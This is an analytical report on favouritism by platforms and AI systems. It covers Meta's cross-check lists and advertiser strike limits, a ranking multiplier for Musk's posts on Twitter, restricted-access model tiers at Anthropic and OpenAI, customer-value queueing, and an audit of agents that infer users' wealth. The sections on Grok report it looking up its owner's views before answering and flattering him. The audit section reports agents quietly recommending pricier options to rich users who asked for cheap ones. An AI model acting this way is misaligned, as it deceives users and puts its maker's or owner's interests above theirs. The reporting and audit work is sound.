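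Meta withheld the names on the list from the Board on privacy grounds. After almost five months, Meta gave it limited data on each entry, such as the country and whether Meta considered the account a business partner. The Board could therefore show how Meta chose people and whom it had an incentive to favour, but not how many dissidents the list protected. Meta's explanation still supports the Board's view, because Meta gives protecting revenue as a reason for listing "advertisers of high value".

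The Board recommended changing who Meta lists rather than abolishing lists. It said Meta should list people likely to post things that matter for human rights or public debate, including journalists, candidates and officials. Meta could also list business partners, but should review their posts separately so that they didn't compete with journalists for reviewers. It should exclude anyone who repeatedly broke the rules, and a large following shouldn't be enough to qualify. Meta would then list people for doing work the public needs instead of for being important, although a politician would still qualify more easily than most of her constituents.

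### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, refused five, and promised to consider one. Its progress report for the second half of 2025 lists eight as still open and two more as closed as complete after Meta carried them out in part. The other 17 that Meta had not refused no longer appear in the report. Meta had probably closed them, though it may not have done everything the Board wanted. The table shows some of the most important recommendations.

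| Recommendation | Meta's first answer | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate human-rights cases from business cases | In part | Open: Meta was still assessing whether it was feasible |
| Publish clear criteria for joining the list | In part | Open |
| Have more than one employee approve each addition | In part | Open |
| Review every listed account at least once a year | In part | Closed, done in part |
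| Use overturn rates to decide how long posts stay up | In part | Closed, done in part |
| Publish regular figures on delays and errors | In part | Open: Meta was checking its data |
| Mark the accounts of listed politicians, media and businesses | Refused | No action |
| Report how many people see rule-breaking posts during the wait | Refused | No action |

The Oversight Board says in an undated document that Meta cleared its backlogs of posts from listed users and cut the list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. Clearing the backlogs matters a great deal because posts stay up until someone reviews them, though Meta says it removes some extremely severe content immediately, even when the post is due for further review.

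Meta refused to mark listed accounts because hackers might target them and their owners might take advantage of the protection. Hacking is a serious worry for dissidents, but the Board had exempted them and other people at risk from the proposal, and many users already assume that a film star or a ministry gets special treatment. Anyone can fill in a form asking to stay off the list, but Meta won't confirm whether they were on it.

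Meta also declined to remove accounts from cross-check solely for breaking the rules repeatedly, arguing that a mistake could still be especially damaging to the community or to "Meta's business interests". It does use violations to decide which accounts to audit sooner. In 2025 it extended an automated version of this check to accounts it had often penalised by mistake, so that staff could quickly reconsider those that frequently broke the rules.

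The list route, now called Sensitive Entity Secondary Review, was still in use at the end of 2025, and Meta was expanding cross-check. Regional teams could nominate accounts before elections and other local events. Staff outside the public-policy teams that usually select these accounts had also begun checking every listed government account. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the public summary of Meta's progress, calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight", but Meta had still not kept its main transparency promise, which was to publish statistics on cross-check regularly.

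Another approach would be to make decisions about all users' content more accurate, which would reduce the advantage of being listed. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta asked the Board in March 2025 about extending cross-check to more users. Meta then invested further in Dynamic Multi Review, the majority-vote system, while its most specialised reviewers continued to handle the most sensitive content, such as posts about activism and journalism.

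Meta had also announced that it would stop searching proactively for less severe violations, because its efforts had led to "too many mistakes". The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) notes that Meta gave no data on its error rates. Fewer automatic flags should mean fewer wrongful removals for everyone, but also more undetected harmful posts. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's decisions are now as accurate for ordinary users as for users on the cross-check list.

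Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. If these systems can consider context as well as the Early Response Team does, careful review will no longer be scarce, and Meta will have much less reason to reserve it for some accounts.

### Eight flags or five hundred strikes

Meta can also treat advertisers differently according to their value to the company. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in an article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. According to other documents, some bigger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

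Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Suppose Meta's software wrongly flags one honest advertisement in 1,000. A shop that runs 8,000 advertisements would get eight false flags, and an equally honest company that runs 500,000 would get 500. A fixed limit on the number of flags would therefore be unfair to large advertisers.

But that argument supports judging advertisers by their rate of violations, or checking flags on large ones by hand. It doesn't justify tolerating 500 strikes that turn out to be correct. A large fraudulent advertiser is also likely to cheat more people than a small one. Reuters reported that four campaigns Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month.

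The documents also describe Meta's general approach to suspected fraud. It banned an advertiser automatically only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged likely scammers more to win ad auctions. This made fraud less profitable, but Meta earned more from each scam ad that still ran. In the first half of 2025, according to one document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers couldn't take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

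Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, said the documents presented "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The article contains no reply from him about the 500 strikes.

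Reuters didn't say whether the High Value Accounts were on the cross-check lists, but the two practices differ in any case. Cross-check is at least meant to determine whether a post breaks the rules, whereas a higher strike limit allows an account more recorded violations. An advertiser's importance to Meta doesn't benefit the people who lose their savings to its fraudulent advertisement.

### Protection for news media in European law

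The European Union openly gives news organisations special protection based on their role. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers the largest online platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. To seek this protection, a news organisation must declare to the platform that it discloses its owners, is editorially independent of governments and political parties, answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation, and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review.

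If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give the organisation its reasons before removing or restricting content for breaking the platform's own rules. The organisation normally has 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis. The platform still makes the final decision. The procedure doesn't apply to illegal content or to steps the platform takes under its legal duties to protect children and reduce systemic risks.

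This is a better design than Meta's list in several ways. The conditions are in a public law, and a local newspaper can apply on the same terms as a national broadcaster, whatever it spends on advertising. Users can see which organisations have made a declaration. The guaranteed delay is one day, compared with an average of 12 days for American posts under cross-check in 2021 and 2022. Because the protection belongs to a role, a celebrity can't get it merely by being famous.

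While the law was being drafted, groups that campaign against disinformation, such as EU DisinfoLab, warned that propaganda outlets could declare themselves news media and keep false stories online during the hours when they spread fastest. Some publishers thought the protection too weak, because the platform still makes the final decision. The Act partly addresses the disinformation concern by requiring a platform with reasonable doubts about an outlet's regulatory status to ask the regulator, though this is a poor safeguard in a country where the government controls the regulator. The Act leaves practical details of the declaration to guidelines from the European Commission.

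A bystander who films police violence on her phone would usually have no claim to this protection, because she doesn't run a news organisation. Meta could add her to the cross-check list, since it gives a viral live video of police violence as an example of when it might do so, but it would have to notice her in time. A rule that any post likely to be wrongly flagged gets a human review before it is removed, whoever posted it, would protect her better.

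## X, Grok and restricted models: favour for an owner and access by profession

Meta's lists cover hundreds of thousands of accounts. A 2023 report described a much larger favour at Twitter for one account, that of its owner, Elon Musk, who bought the company in October 2022 and renamed it X the following year. Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company, xAI, has also given his opinions and talents unusual weight. Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers use less restricted AI models because of the work they do. A security engineer can use such a model to protect other people, but it's hard to name anyone besides Musk who gains when his posts spread further.

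### A multiplier for the owner's posts

On the night of the Super Bowl in February 2023, Musk and President Biden both posted support for the same team. Biden's post got about 29 million views and Musk's about 9 million. At 2:36 the next morning, Musk's cousin James asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform", according to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023) in Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies. Platformer reported that the engineers then multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000.

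A multiplier that large nearly exempts Musk's posts from ranking. Suppose the software scores each post from 0 to 1 by how likely a reader is to respond. Any post by Musk that scored above 0.001 would then rank above everyone else's posts, even those with a perfect score. Bentham's dictum rules out this kind of multiplier, though only places in a feed were at stake here.

Platformer based its report on interviews and internal documents. Musk called the article "bogus", blamed a "disgruntled employee" and said Twitter would sue, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*.

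Six weeks later Twitter published much of its recommendation code, which included a label called "author_is_elon". Senior engineers said they used it to track how his posts performed (Capelouto, 2023, *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm*). Other labels marked Democrats, Republicans and "power users". The technology writer Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the reality behind them was "probably pretty boring". He may be right, since a label that counts posts doesn't change how they rank, so the code doesn't confirm the multiplier. Twitter soon removed the labels from the public code.

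Counting can still affect ranking indirectly. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that the code fed measurements of Musk's experience of Twitter into the company's platform for testing changes, which Twitter had historically used to decide which changes to release. Suppose engineers test 20 changes that are equally good for readers, and ten of them happen to reduce Musk's reach. If managers release only the other ten, the ranking will drift in his favour, but an auditor who reads the code will find no instruction to favour him. The published code doesn't show whether managers used the measurements this way.

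Musk's best defence is that he owned the platform. Nobody has a right to a place in other people's feeds, and a newspaper proprietor can put his own column on the front page. But newspaper readers can see whose column it is and who put it there, while Twitter called its main feed "For You", which suggested that posts were chosen to suit the reader. Ownership might give Musk the right to promote his posts, but he could have labelled them as promoted, and his owning the company is no reason for readers to want them. An owner's post might deserve extra reach if it warned users about a security breach, but the same would be true of anyone's warning, and it wouldn't justify promoting an owner's post about football.

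### Grok looks up its owner

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a contested question. Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt, as he describes in his blog post *Grok*. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before it answers* (2025) reports that other users saw the same behaviour with questions about abortion and US immigration.

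Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk. In a statement Willison quotes, xAI said that when someone asks "What do you think?", the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, but it also identifies xAI as its maker and looks up what the company or Musk has said in order "to align itself with the company". This is a plausible case of favour by inference. Unlike Gemini's reaction to ZIP codes, it was easy to detect because users could see the searches.

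By 15 July xAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. The Decoder reports that the company conceded the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the model itself.

Four months later, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, and xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", questions designed to make a model misbehave. That could explain some of the posts, but The Daily Beast noted that many of the questions were open-ended.

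Someone could distinguish between the two explanations by asking Grok each question again with another famous businessman in Musk's place. If the questions caused the praise, Grok should also rate the other man fitter than LeBron James. Deleting posts changes what the public sees but not the model. The July change to the prompt evidently didn't prevent the praise, which isn't surprising because it addressed where Grok looked for opinions, not how it assessed its owner.

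A user who asks Grok about abortion and gets a version of Musk's view may mistake it for an independent judgement. A company can openly build a chatbot with a political outlook, much as a newspaper has an editorial line. But xAI can't easily defend Grok on those grounds, since it advertised Grok as truth-seeking and disowned the behaviour.

Other developers have written rules against this kind of favour. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm its conduct could do to the company. Beyond that, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, so it should help a journalist with a critical story about Anthropic as readily as with one about any other firm. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, calls for consistent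 standards and equitable treatment of all users, individuals and groups, including the people who wrote it, but allows differences where context or instructions justify them. These rules are better than none, but they describe how the companies want their models to behave. xAI says it didn't want Grok to consult Musk either, so outsiders still need to test the models.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

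Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all paying users, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is for approved applicants in cybersecurity and biomedical research. They are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Both cost the same per word, so customers can't pay more to avoid the safeguards.

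Anthropic's reason is that someone could misuse the model to carry out large cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when the safeguards flag a request to Fable, most applications send it to an older, weaker model. Ordinary users seem to lose little outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

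The safeguards affect some users much more than others, however. When Anthropic introduced the arrangement in June 2026, it estimated that they would be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That average can include millions of people who never trigger the safeguards and a few who trigger them all day. In August, Anthropic was still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development on Fable, so a drug researcher without special access couldn't use it for her main work.

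Access for security work began in April with Project Glasswing. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the programme grew from about 50 partner organisations to about 200. In October Anthropic expanded a second programme and divided it into three tiers, which it describes in *Cyber Verification Program*. The middle tier's name refers to red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

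| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and building tools for them | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

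Anthropic checks who applicants are as well as what they do. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices, which for the upper two tiers include background checks. An in-house red team must also show evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

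Even after approval, extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in all three tiers, and the biology safeguards stay in place. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. These conditions tie the favour to a task much more closely than a general exemption for trusted customers would.

### Who is left out

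Independent researchers can get Mythos, but only with Defense Access. Those who build test attacks can't apply for the tier that covers that work. A testing firm can meet the evidence requirement with one recent credit for finding a vulnerability recorded in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, so it may qualify where an individual with 20 credits can't.

Anthropic could reply that firms are easier to hold responsible and can control which devices their staff use. These are real differences, but in supervision rather than skill. A university or an established open-source foundation might supervise independent researchers, who could then qualify for the middle tier through their work.

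The evidence requirements also favour established organisations. In-house red teams can use an annual report, a recognised certificate or a year-old scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws to prove that they have a security programme, but all of these cost money. A small testing firm without an industry listing or a CVE credit must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. These checks can favour rich companies even if nobody at Anthropic prefers them. Stanford's vaccine formula similarly favoured senior doctors because it relied on records that they were more likely to have.

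Free users can't join. This may make monitoring easier, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software has to pay for a subscription before she can show that she needs the model. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, whereas people refused priority on the American mobile network can appeal to a federal regulator. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

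OpenAI runs comparable schemes. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers. Individuals can verify themselves and companies can apply for their teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states OpenAI's principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Members of another scheme, Daybreak, must describe their professional use, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that this won't prevent all misuse.

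OpenAI's life sciences programme has been narrower. The company describes it as open to select institutions that have service agreements with it, after a review of their biosafety and security controls. Requiring these controls is easy to defend, since a careless laboratory can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. It's less clear why a safe laboratory should also need a commercial agreement, except that a contract gives OpenAI a way to enforce its conditions.

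### What an unchecked claim is worth

A model can't see whether the person typing "I'm a penetration tester" is telling the truth. To see how much checking matters, suppose each honest user who gets help does 1 unit of good and each attacker does 1,000 units of harm. If a is the share of attackers among the people who get help, helping does more good than harm when

(1 − a) × 1 > a × 1,000

which means when a is below about 0.1%. Now suppose 10,000 people ask, of whom 100 are attackers. Their share is 1%, so a company that has to treat everyone alike should refuse them all.

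Asking people to state their profession changes almost nothing, because attackers can type the same sentence. If 90% of each group claims to be a professional, attackers still make up 1% of the claimants. If a document check passes 80% of the honest users and 2% of the attackers, 7,920 honest users and two attackers get through, and the attackers' share falls to about 0.025%. The company can now help everyone who passes, for a net gain of 5,920 units. The check also turns away 1,980 honest people, who are a large part of its downside and will rarely appear in any report of misuse.

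The figures are invented, and a harm of 1,000 units would be far too high for most questions. If the most harm an unqualified person could do with an answer were ten units, the threshold would rise to about 9% and the company could help everybody. Professional checks are therefore justified for requests to build attack tools, but not for questions about choosing a password.

The developers' written rules are based on similar reasoning. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best way of responding to all of them. In the constitution's example, Claude can give more latitude to someone who asks about maximum doses of a medicine if there is good evidence that she is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors. A business that builds a product on Claude can also tell it to trust what users say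 about their jobs, which might be sensible for a hospital that has already checked its staff at login.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats claims to authority more strictly. In the 2025 version, a message's authority depends on the channel it arrives through, so a user who claims to work for OpenAI gets no extra power to override the rules. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Under either approach, a user's claim to be a senator would be an even weaker reason to relax the rules, because even if true, it wouldn't usually make a dangerous answer safer.

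### The owner's role and the engineer's role

Owning a company is a role, as being a security engineer is, so the two cases do not differ simply because Musk has standing and the engineer has a role. Anyone can check who owns X, and if Musk sold it, his successor might get the same multiplier. Personal gain does not distinguish the cases either, since the engineer may earn more by having a better tool than her competitors.

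The two cases differ in whether the favour helps someone do work that other people need. An engineer with Mythos can find a flaw in hospital software before a criminal does, which benefits patients. A company can limit her access to that work, and can test whether the access helps by counting the flaws that approved users find and fix. Musk could run X equally well if his posts ranked like everyone else's, and the favour he received took views away from other people's posts.

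The favours also affect other people differently. Each reader sees a limited number of posts, so showing one of Musk's displaces someone else's. Giving one hospital's engineer access to Mythos doesn't take it away from another's, except when computing power is short. The main danger is that a careless or dishonest approved user will harm outsiders, so the checks matter more here than they would for a place in a queue.

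Access by profession can become a reward for standing if companies stop asking what work the access is for. If the team that needed Mythos left a large bank, and the bank kept its approval because it was a valued customer, the favour would resemble Meta's lists of advertisers. Anthropic requires everyone a customer adds to the upper two tiers to belong to the team named in the application. That is a good rule, provided somebody rechecks the names after the first approval.

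## Customer service: value scores and assistants that infer wealth

Companies have long sorted customers by their worth to the business. Many use customer lifetime value, an estimate of the profit a customer will bring over the whole relationship. It measures a person's importance to one firm, not to society, but it often draws on wealth, age and address. A related problem is that some AI assistants infer how rich their user is and change their recommendations accordingly, without being told to.

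### From profit to a score

In the simplest version, a customer brings in a yearly profit m and has a chance r of staying for each further year. The firm discounts later profits at a yearly rate d, because money now is worth more than money later. If the first year's profit arrives today, the customer's lifetime value is

CLV = m(1 + d) / (1 + d − r)

Suppose two customers of a phone company each bring in $200 a year, and d is 10%. A customer with a 90% chance of staying each year is worth $1,100, while one with a 60% chance is worth $440. They pay the same amount, so the whole difference comes from a prediction about how likely each is to stay.

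Real models use far more information. *On Hold for 45 Minutes?* (Safdar, 2018), a Wall Street Journal investigation, drew on interviews with people who built the scores and helped companies use them. One firm that worked with airlines and banks could use more than 5,000 pieces of data per customer. Data brokers sold facts such as the number of bedrooms in a house. A firm that scored car buyers used ZIP codes as a proxy for income and rated people with a luxury store's credit card above people with a discount chain's. Older people could score lower because they have fewer years left to buy things. Some companies assumed single people made better customers, and others assumed the opposite.

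Peter Fader, a marketing professor who helped popularise the scores, told Safdar that companies need only a customer's past transactions to predict future behaviour. If he is right, a firm can't easily justify using a postcode or marital status by saying it makes the scores more accurate.

### What the score decides

Some mobile carriers sent calls from valuable customers straight to their best call centre if those customers seemed likely to leave. Airlines used scores to help decide who got seat upgrades, and some online shops used them to decide which angry emails to answer first. A spokeswoman for the carrier Sprint said it routed calls mainly by the reason for the call, but that lifetime value was "one of many ways we guide customer interactions". Most of the companies Safdar contacted declined to comment, so her article is good evidence that the practice existed but doesn't reliably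 show how common it was.

Even a purely selfish firm should sometimes answer a less valuable customer first, because it gains from a quick answer only if the answer changes what the customer does. In the phone company's case, keeping the loyal customer at her next renewal is worth $1,000 today, and keeping the other is worth $400. If a quick answer raises the loyal customer's chance of renewing by one percentage point and the other's by ten, the firm gains $10 from the first and $40 from the second, so it should answer the second first. Firms seem to understand this, since some withheld discounts from good customers until those customers threatened to leave. "Why waste a 25% offer when the person is going to buy anyway?" asked Jerry Jao, whose company advised retailers.

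Evidence about today's AI service systems comes mostly from people selling them. Parloa (2026), which makes AI agents for call centres, advises companies to link signals from calls, such as the caller's emotional tone, to rules on routing, retention offers and escalation, and to review these against customer value. *The Human Touch Paradox*, an article in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline, recommends human staff for VIPs and other high-value customers. If companies follow that advice, favoured treatment will increasingly mean being able to reach a person at all.

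Cisco's *AI Routing for Webex Contact Center* (2026) describes call-routing software that tracks a performance measure the client chooses or defines. A client that chose sales per call could end up favouring richer callers without intending to, even if it gave callers no value score.

Roland Berger's *Putting customer lifetime value to work for your customers* (2017) predicts that AI will apply the same rules as human agents, only "in a more rigid way". That rigidity could help or hurt customers. An employee may ignore the value percentile on her screen and help a low-scoring caller generously, while software would do this only if its rules allowed it. But software also won't favour a caller who sounds important, unless it is a language model that reacts to such cues.

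### Who waits for the priority callers

Suppose one agent takes calls that last five minutes on average. Callers arrive at random, nobody hangs up, and the agent is busy 90% of the time. Priority callers go ahead of everyone else but don't interrupt a call in progress. Let s be the average length of a call, ρ the share of the time the agent is busy, and p the share of callers with priority. If call lengths vary in the way queueing textbooks usually assume (an exponential distribution), the average waits are:

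- First come, first served: ρs / (1 − ρ)
- Priority callers: ρs / (1 − pρ)
- Everyone else: ρs / [(1 − pρ)(1 − ρ)]

Here ρs is the average time a new caller waits for the current call to end, counting zero when the agent is free. In this example it is 4.5 minutes.

| Share of callers with priority | Priority callers' wait (minutes) | Everyone else's wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 |
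| 10% | 4.9 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 82 |
| 90% | 24 | 237 |

The average wait across all callers is 45 minutes in every row, so priority only moves waiting from some people to others. When a tenth of callers have priority, each of them saves 40 minutes and the others each wait about four and a half minutes longer, which may seem tolerable. When half have priority, the others wait 37 minutes longer than in a fair queue.

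The last row also describes a firm that sends its least valuable 10% of callers to the back of the queue. The rest save 21 minutes each, while those at the back wait almost four hours or, more realistically, give up. Serving a few VIPs first delays each of the other callers only slightly, but serving a few unwanted customers last makes each of them wait far longer. This is plausible, since Safdar found that customers whom a firm expected to cost more than they spent could have a negative score.

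Priority matters much less when the agent has time to spare. At 50% load, everyone waits five minutes without priority, and giving priority to a tenth of callers adds only about 16 seconds to the others' wait. Waits are shorter with several agents, but at 90% load ordinary callers still wait ten times as long as priority callers.

AI could therefore make the dispute less important by reducing the load. If it handled one call in nine, the human agent would be busy 80% of the time and the average wait would fall from 45 minutes to 20. That would help ordinary callers more than ending priority for the top tenth. But AI tends to take the easy calls. If the remaining calls averaged 5.6 minutes, the agent would be as busy as before and the average wait would rise to about 51 minutes.

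### Have good customers earned it?

Defenders of these scores can say that customers pay for better treatment. Sunil Gupta of Harvard Business School told Safdar, "The more profitable you are, the better service you will get." That fairly describes a premium support contract, but not the case of the two phone customers, who pay the same bill. If the firm answers one sooner because it expects her to stay longer, she hasn't bought anything the other turned down.

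Selling priority openly would be more honest, but customers may hate it. In 2014 the British mobile operator EE tested a £0.50 charge to skip the queue, and the backlash was "swift and brutal", according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Such a charge also wouldn't pay for better service. The agent in the example takes about 11 calls an hour, so if one caller in ten paid, EE would have raised roughly 54p an hour per agent. A firm that sells priority also earns more when the queue is long. Payment is a good justification for priority when the firm uses the money to hire extra staff and limits how long everyone else waits.

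A subtler argument for giving profitable customers priority is that they keep the company going. If they leave, it may have to raise prices or cut service for the rest. This could be true of a small firm with a few large accounts, which could check by measuring how many customers leave after a long wait. Even then, the argument would justify only enough priority to keep those customers. It wouldn't excuse harm to outsiders, such as the victims of large advertisers that Meta allowed more strikes.

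Loyalty seems a better reason. Someone who has paid a company for thirty years may feel that it owes her something, and reciprocity is a reason to agree. But lifetime value usually estimates future revenue. A customer of thirty years who is now 80 could score lower than a man of 30 who joined last week, and her loyalty may be why she isn't offered a discount. A firm that wanted to reward loyalty could count years of custom and tell customers the rule.

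### Secret scores and the firm's own mistakes

Most people Safdar wrote about didn't know they had a score. Unlike credit scores, lifetime values weren't available to consumers, and no government agency monitored them. Secrecy weakens the payment defence, since customers can't agree to terms they don't know exist. It also prevents customers from correcting a record that contains someone else's returned parcels. Pam Dixon, who directs the World Privacy Forum, called for public discussion of the scores' accuracy because a company can in effect accuse someone of being cheap or a fraudster.

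A slow reply from a clothing shop is annoying, but the customer can shop elsewhere. She can't switch as easily when her electricity fails or her bank freezes her account. Roland Berger nevertheless lists banks, insurers, telecoms and energy companies among the firms that want better customer service, and recommends giving priority to callers with higher lifetime value. Urgency is a better basis for priority in essential services, where a company can ask whether a caller has heat before checking how much she spends.

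From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says that a business can instead schedule the conversation within one business day. To keep the average wait to 15 minutes, the agent in the queue example could be busy at most 75% of the time, and about a third of callers would still wait longer. Many firms will probably use the callback. This minimum doesn't stop a company from answering its VIPs in seconds, but it limits how much worse service can get for everyone else.

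Scores are hardest to defend when the caller is complaining about the company's own error. If an airline loses two passengers' bags, it owes both of them their bags, whatever they spend on flights, because the ticket and the mistake create a special obligation. Laks Srinivasan, an executive at the firm with 5,000 data signals, told Safdar that a high-value customer who suffered a real disruption and never complained should get compensation sooner than "someone who is complaining and costing time and money". He was right that people shouldn't have to complain to get what they are owed. His firm tracked lost bags and delays, which are sensible things to base compensation on, but it is wrong to add the customer's value to the calculation.

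Complaints can also lower the score, since the firm counted how often a person had called to complain in the past 90 days, and some banks considered calls to customer service. Suppose a bank charges someone twice for the same payment. She calls, her score falls, and she waits longer next time, so she calls again. A firm can avoid this by leaving out any contact that its own error caused.

### Agents that read their user's finances

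Unlike a shop's scoring system, which works for the shop, a personal AI agent is supposed to work for its user, and it may have access to that person's email and other records. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) reported 325,000 experiments on whether such agents treat richer users differently. They created 32 fictional people, all called Alex, one for each combination of five attributes: rich or poor, senior or junior job, good or bad health, stable or disrupted life, and high- or low-income neighbourhood. Each Alex asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a PhD programme in computer science. The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200, with the same prices for everyone.

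Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to rich users. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect. The flights it recommended to rich users cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, and the insurance cost an average of $284 more a month. For OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, the gap for flights was only $13. It looked up the user's finances but barely used them, so an agent with access to this information doesn't have to act on it.

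To see what caused the gap, Priyanshu and colleagues changed what the agents could read. These are the gaps for flights in three of the models:

| What the agent could read | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| Profile without employment | $123 | $224 | $197 |
| Profile without finances | −$1 | $4 | $17 |
| Subject lines of emails only | $0 | −$2 | −$1 |
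| Two emails | $149 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $41 | $59 | $91 |

Hiding a person's job didn't reduce the gap, because the agent could still read about her finances. Hiding it sometimes made the gap larger. For insurance, GPT-5.5's gap rose 40%, from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model gave more weight to the remaining financial details.

Hiding the finances almost eliminated the gap, but that doesn't show that the agent had stopped inferring wealth. Every rich Alex had a poor counterpart with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood, so the agent saw two identical people once the finances were hidden. The average gap had to vanish, even if the agent was treating every executive as rich. Outside the experiment, executives usually are richer than hourly workers, so an agent that guesses wealth from a job title could keep steering customers after they had hidden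 their income.

An assistant can also infer wealth from a customer's emails when a field is hidden. Each Alex had ten emails, with the same subject lines for rich and poor. One headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in the rich version and wages of $31,400 in the poor one. Claude and Gemini had larger gaps between rich and poor after opening two emails than after opening all ten. When Gemini could open only two, it chose both of the financial ones in 97% of trials. Limiting how much an agent reads can therefore widen the gap if the agent chooses what to read.

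It isn't clear that all this harms anyone. A rich traveller may want a more comfortable seat, and a poor student may be glad to see fully funded programmes first. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this and say they didn't measure whether users were worse off. Knowing about the user raised the average flight price by $85 for the rich and lowered it by $51 for the poor, so the person treated as important often just pays more. The poor can still lose out in ways that prices don't show, because the agents tended to recommend higher-ranked universities to rich applicants, and a poor applicant may never see a programme that would have admitted and funded her.

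The agents' behavior is much harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest option. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The replies rarely included any mention of a trade-off between price and other factors, so a rich user would have had little reason to suspect that cheaper flights were available.

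Giving a limit such as "under $200" worked better than asking for something cheap. It brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test an instruction to ignore the user's finances. A one-sentence instruction of that kind helped in Wong's triage test, so it would be worth trying here.

### Names and academic rank

Customer service software usually has a caller's name even when it has no information about her income. In their June 2026 audit, Abeliuk and colleagues put 118 combinations of Chilean first names and surnames into nine kinds of requests for advice and found that some models respond differently to high- and low-status names. On employment, GPT-4o mini's answers to the two groups differed in positive tone by about half a standard deviation. Its answers to high-status names used more words about networks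 and action, while its answers to low-status names had more hedging, more emphatic phrases and more warm but general words, such as "exceptional".

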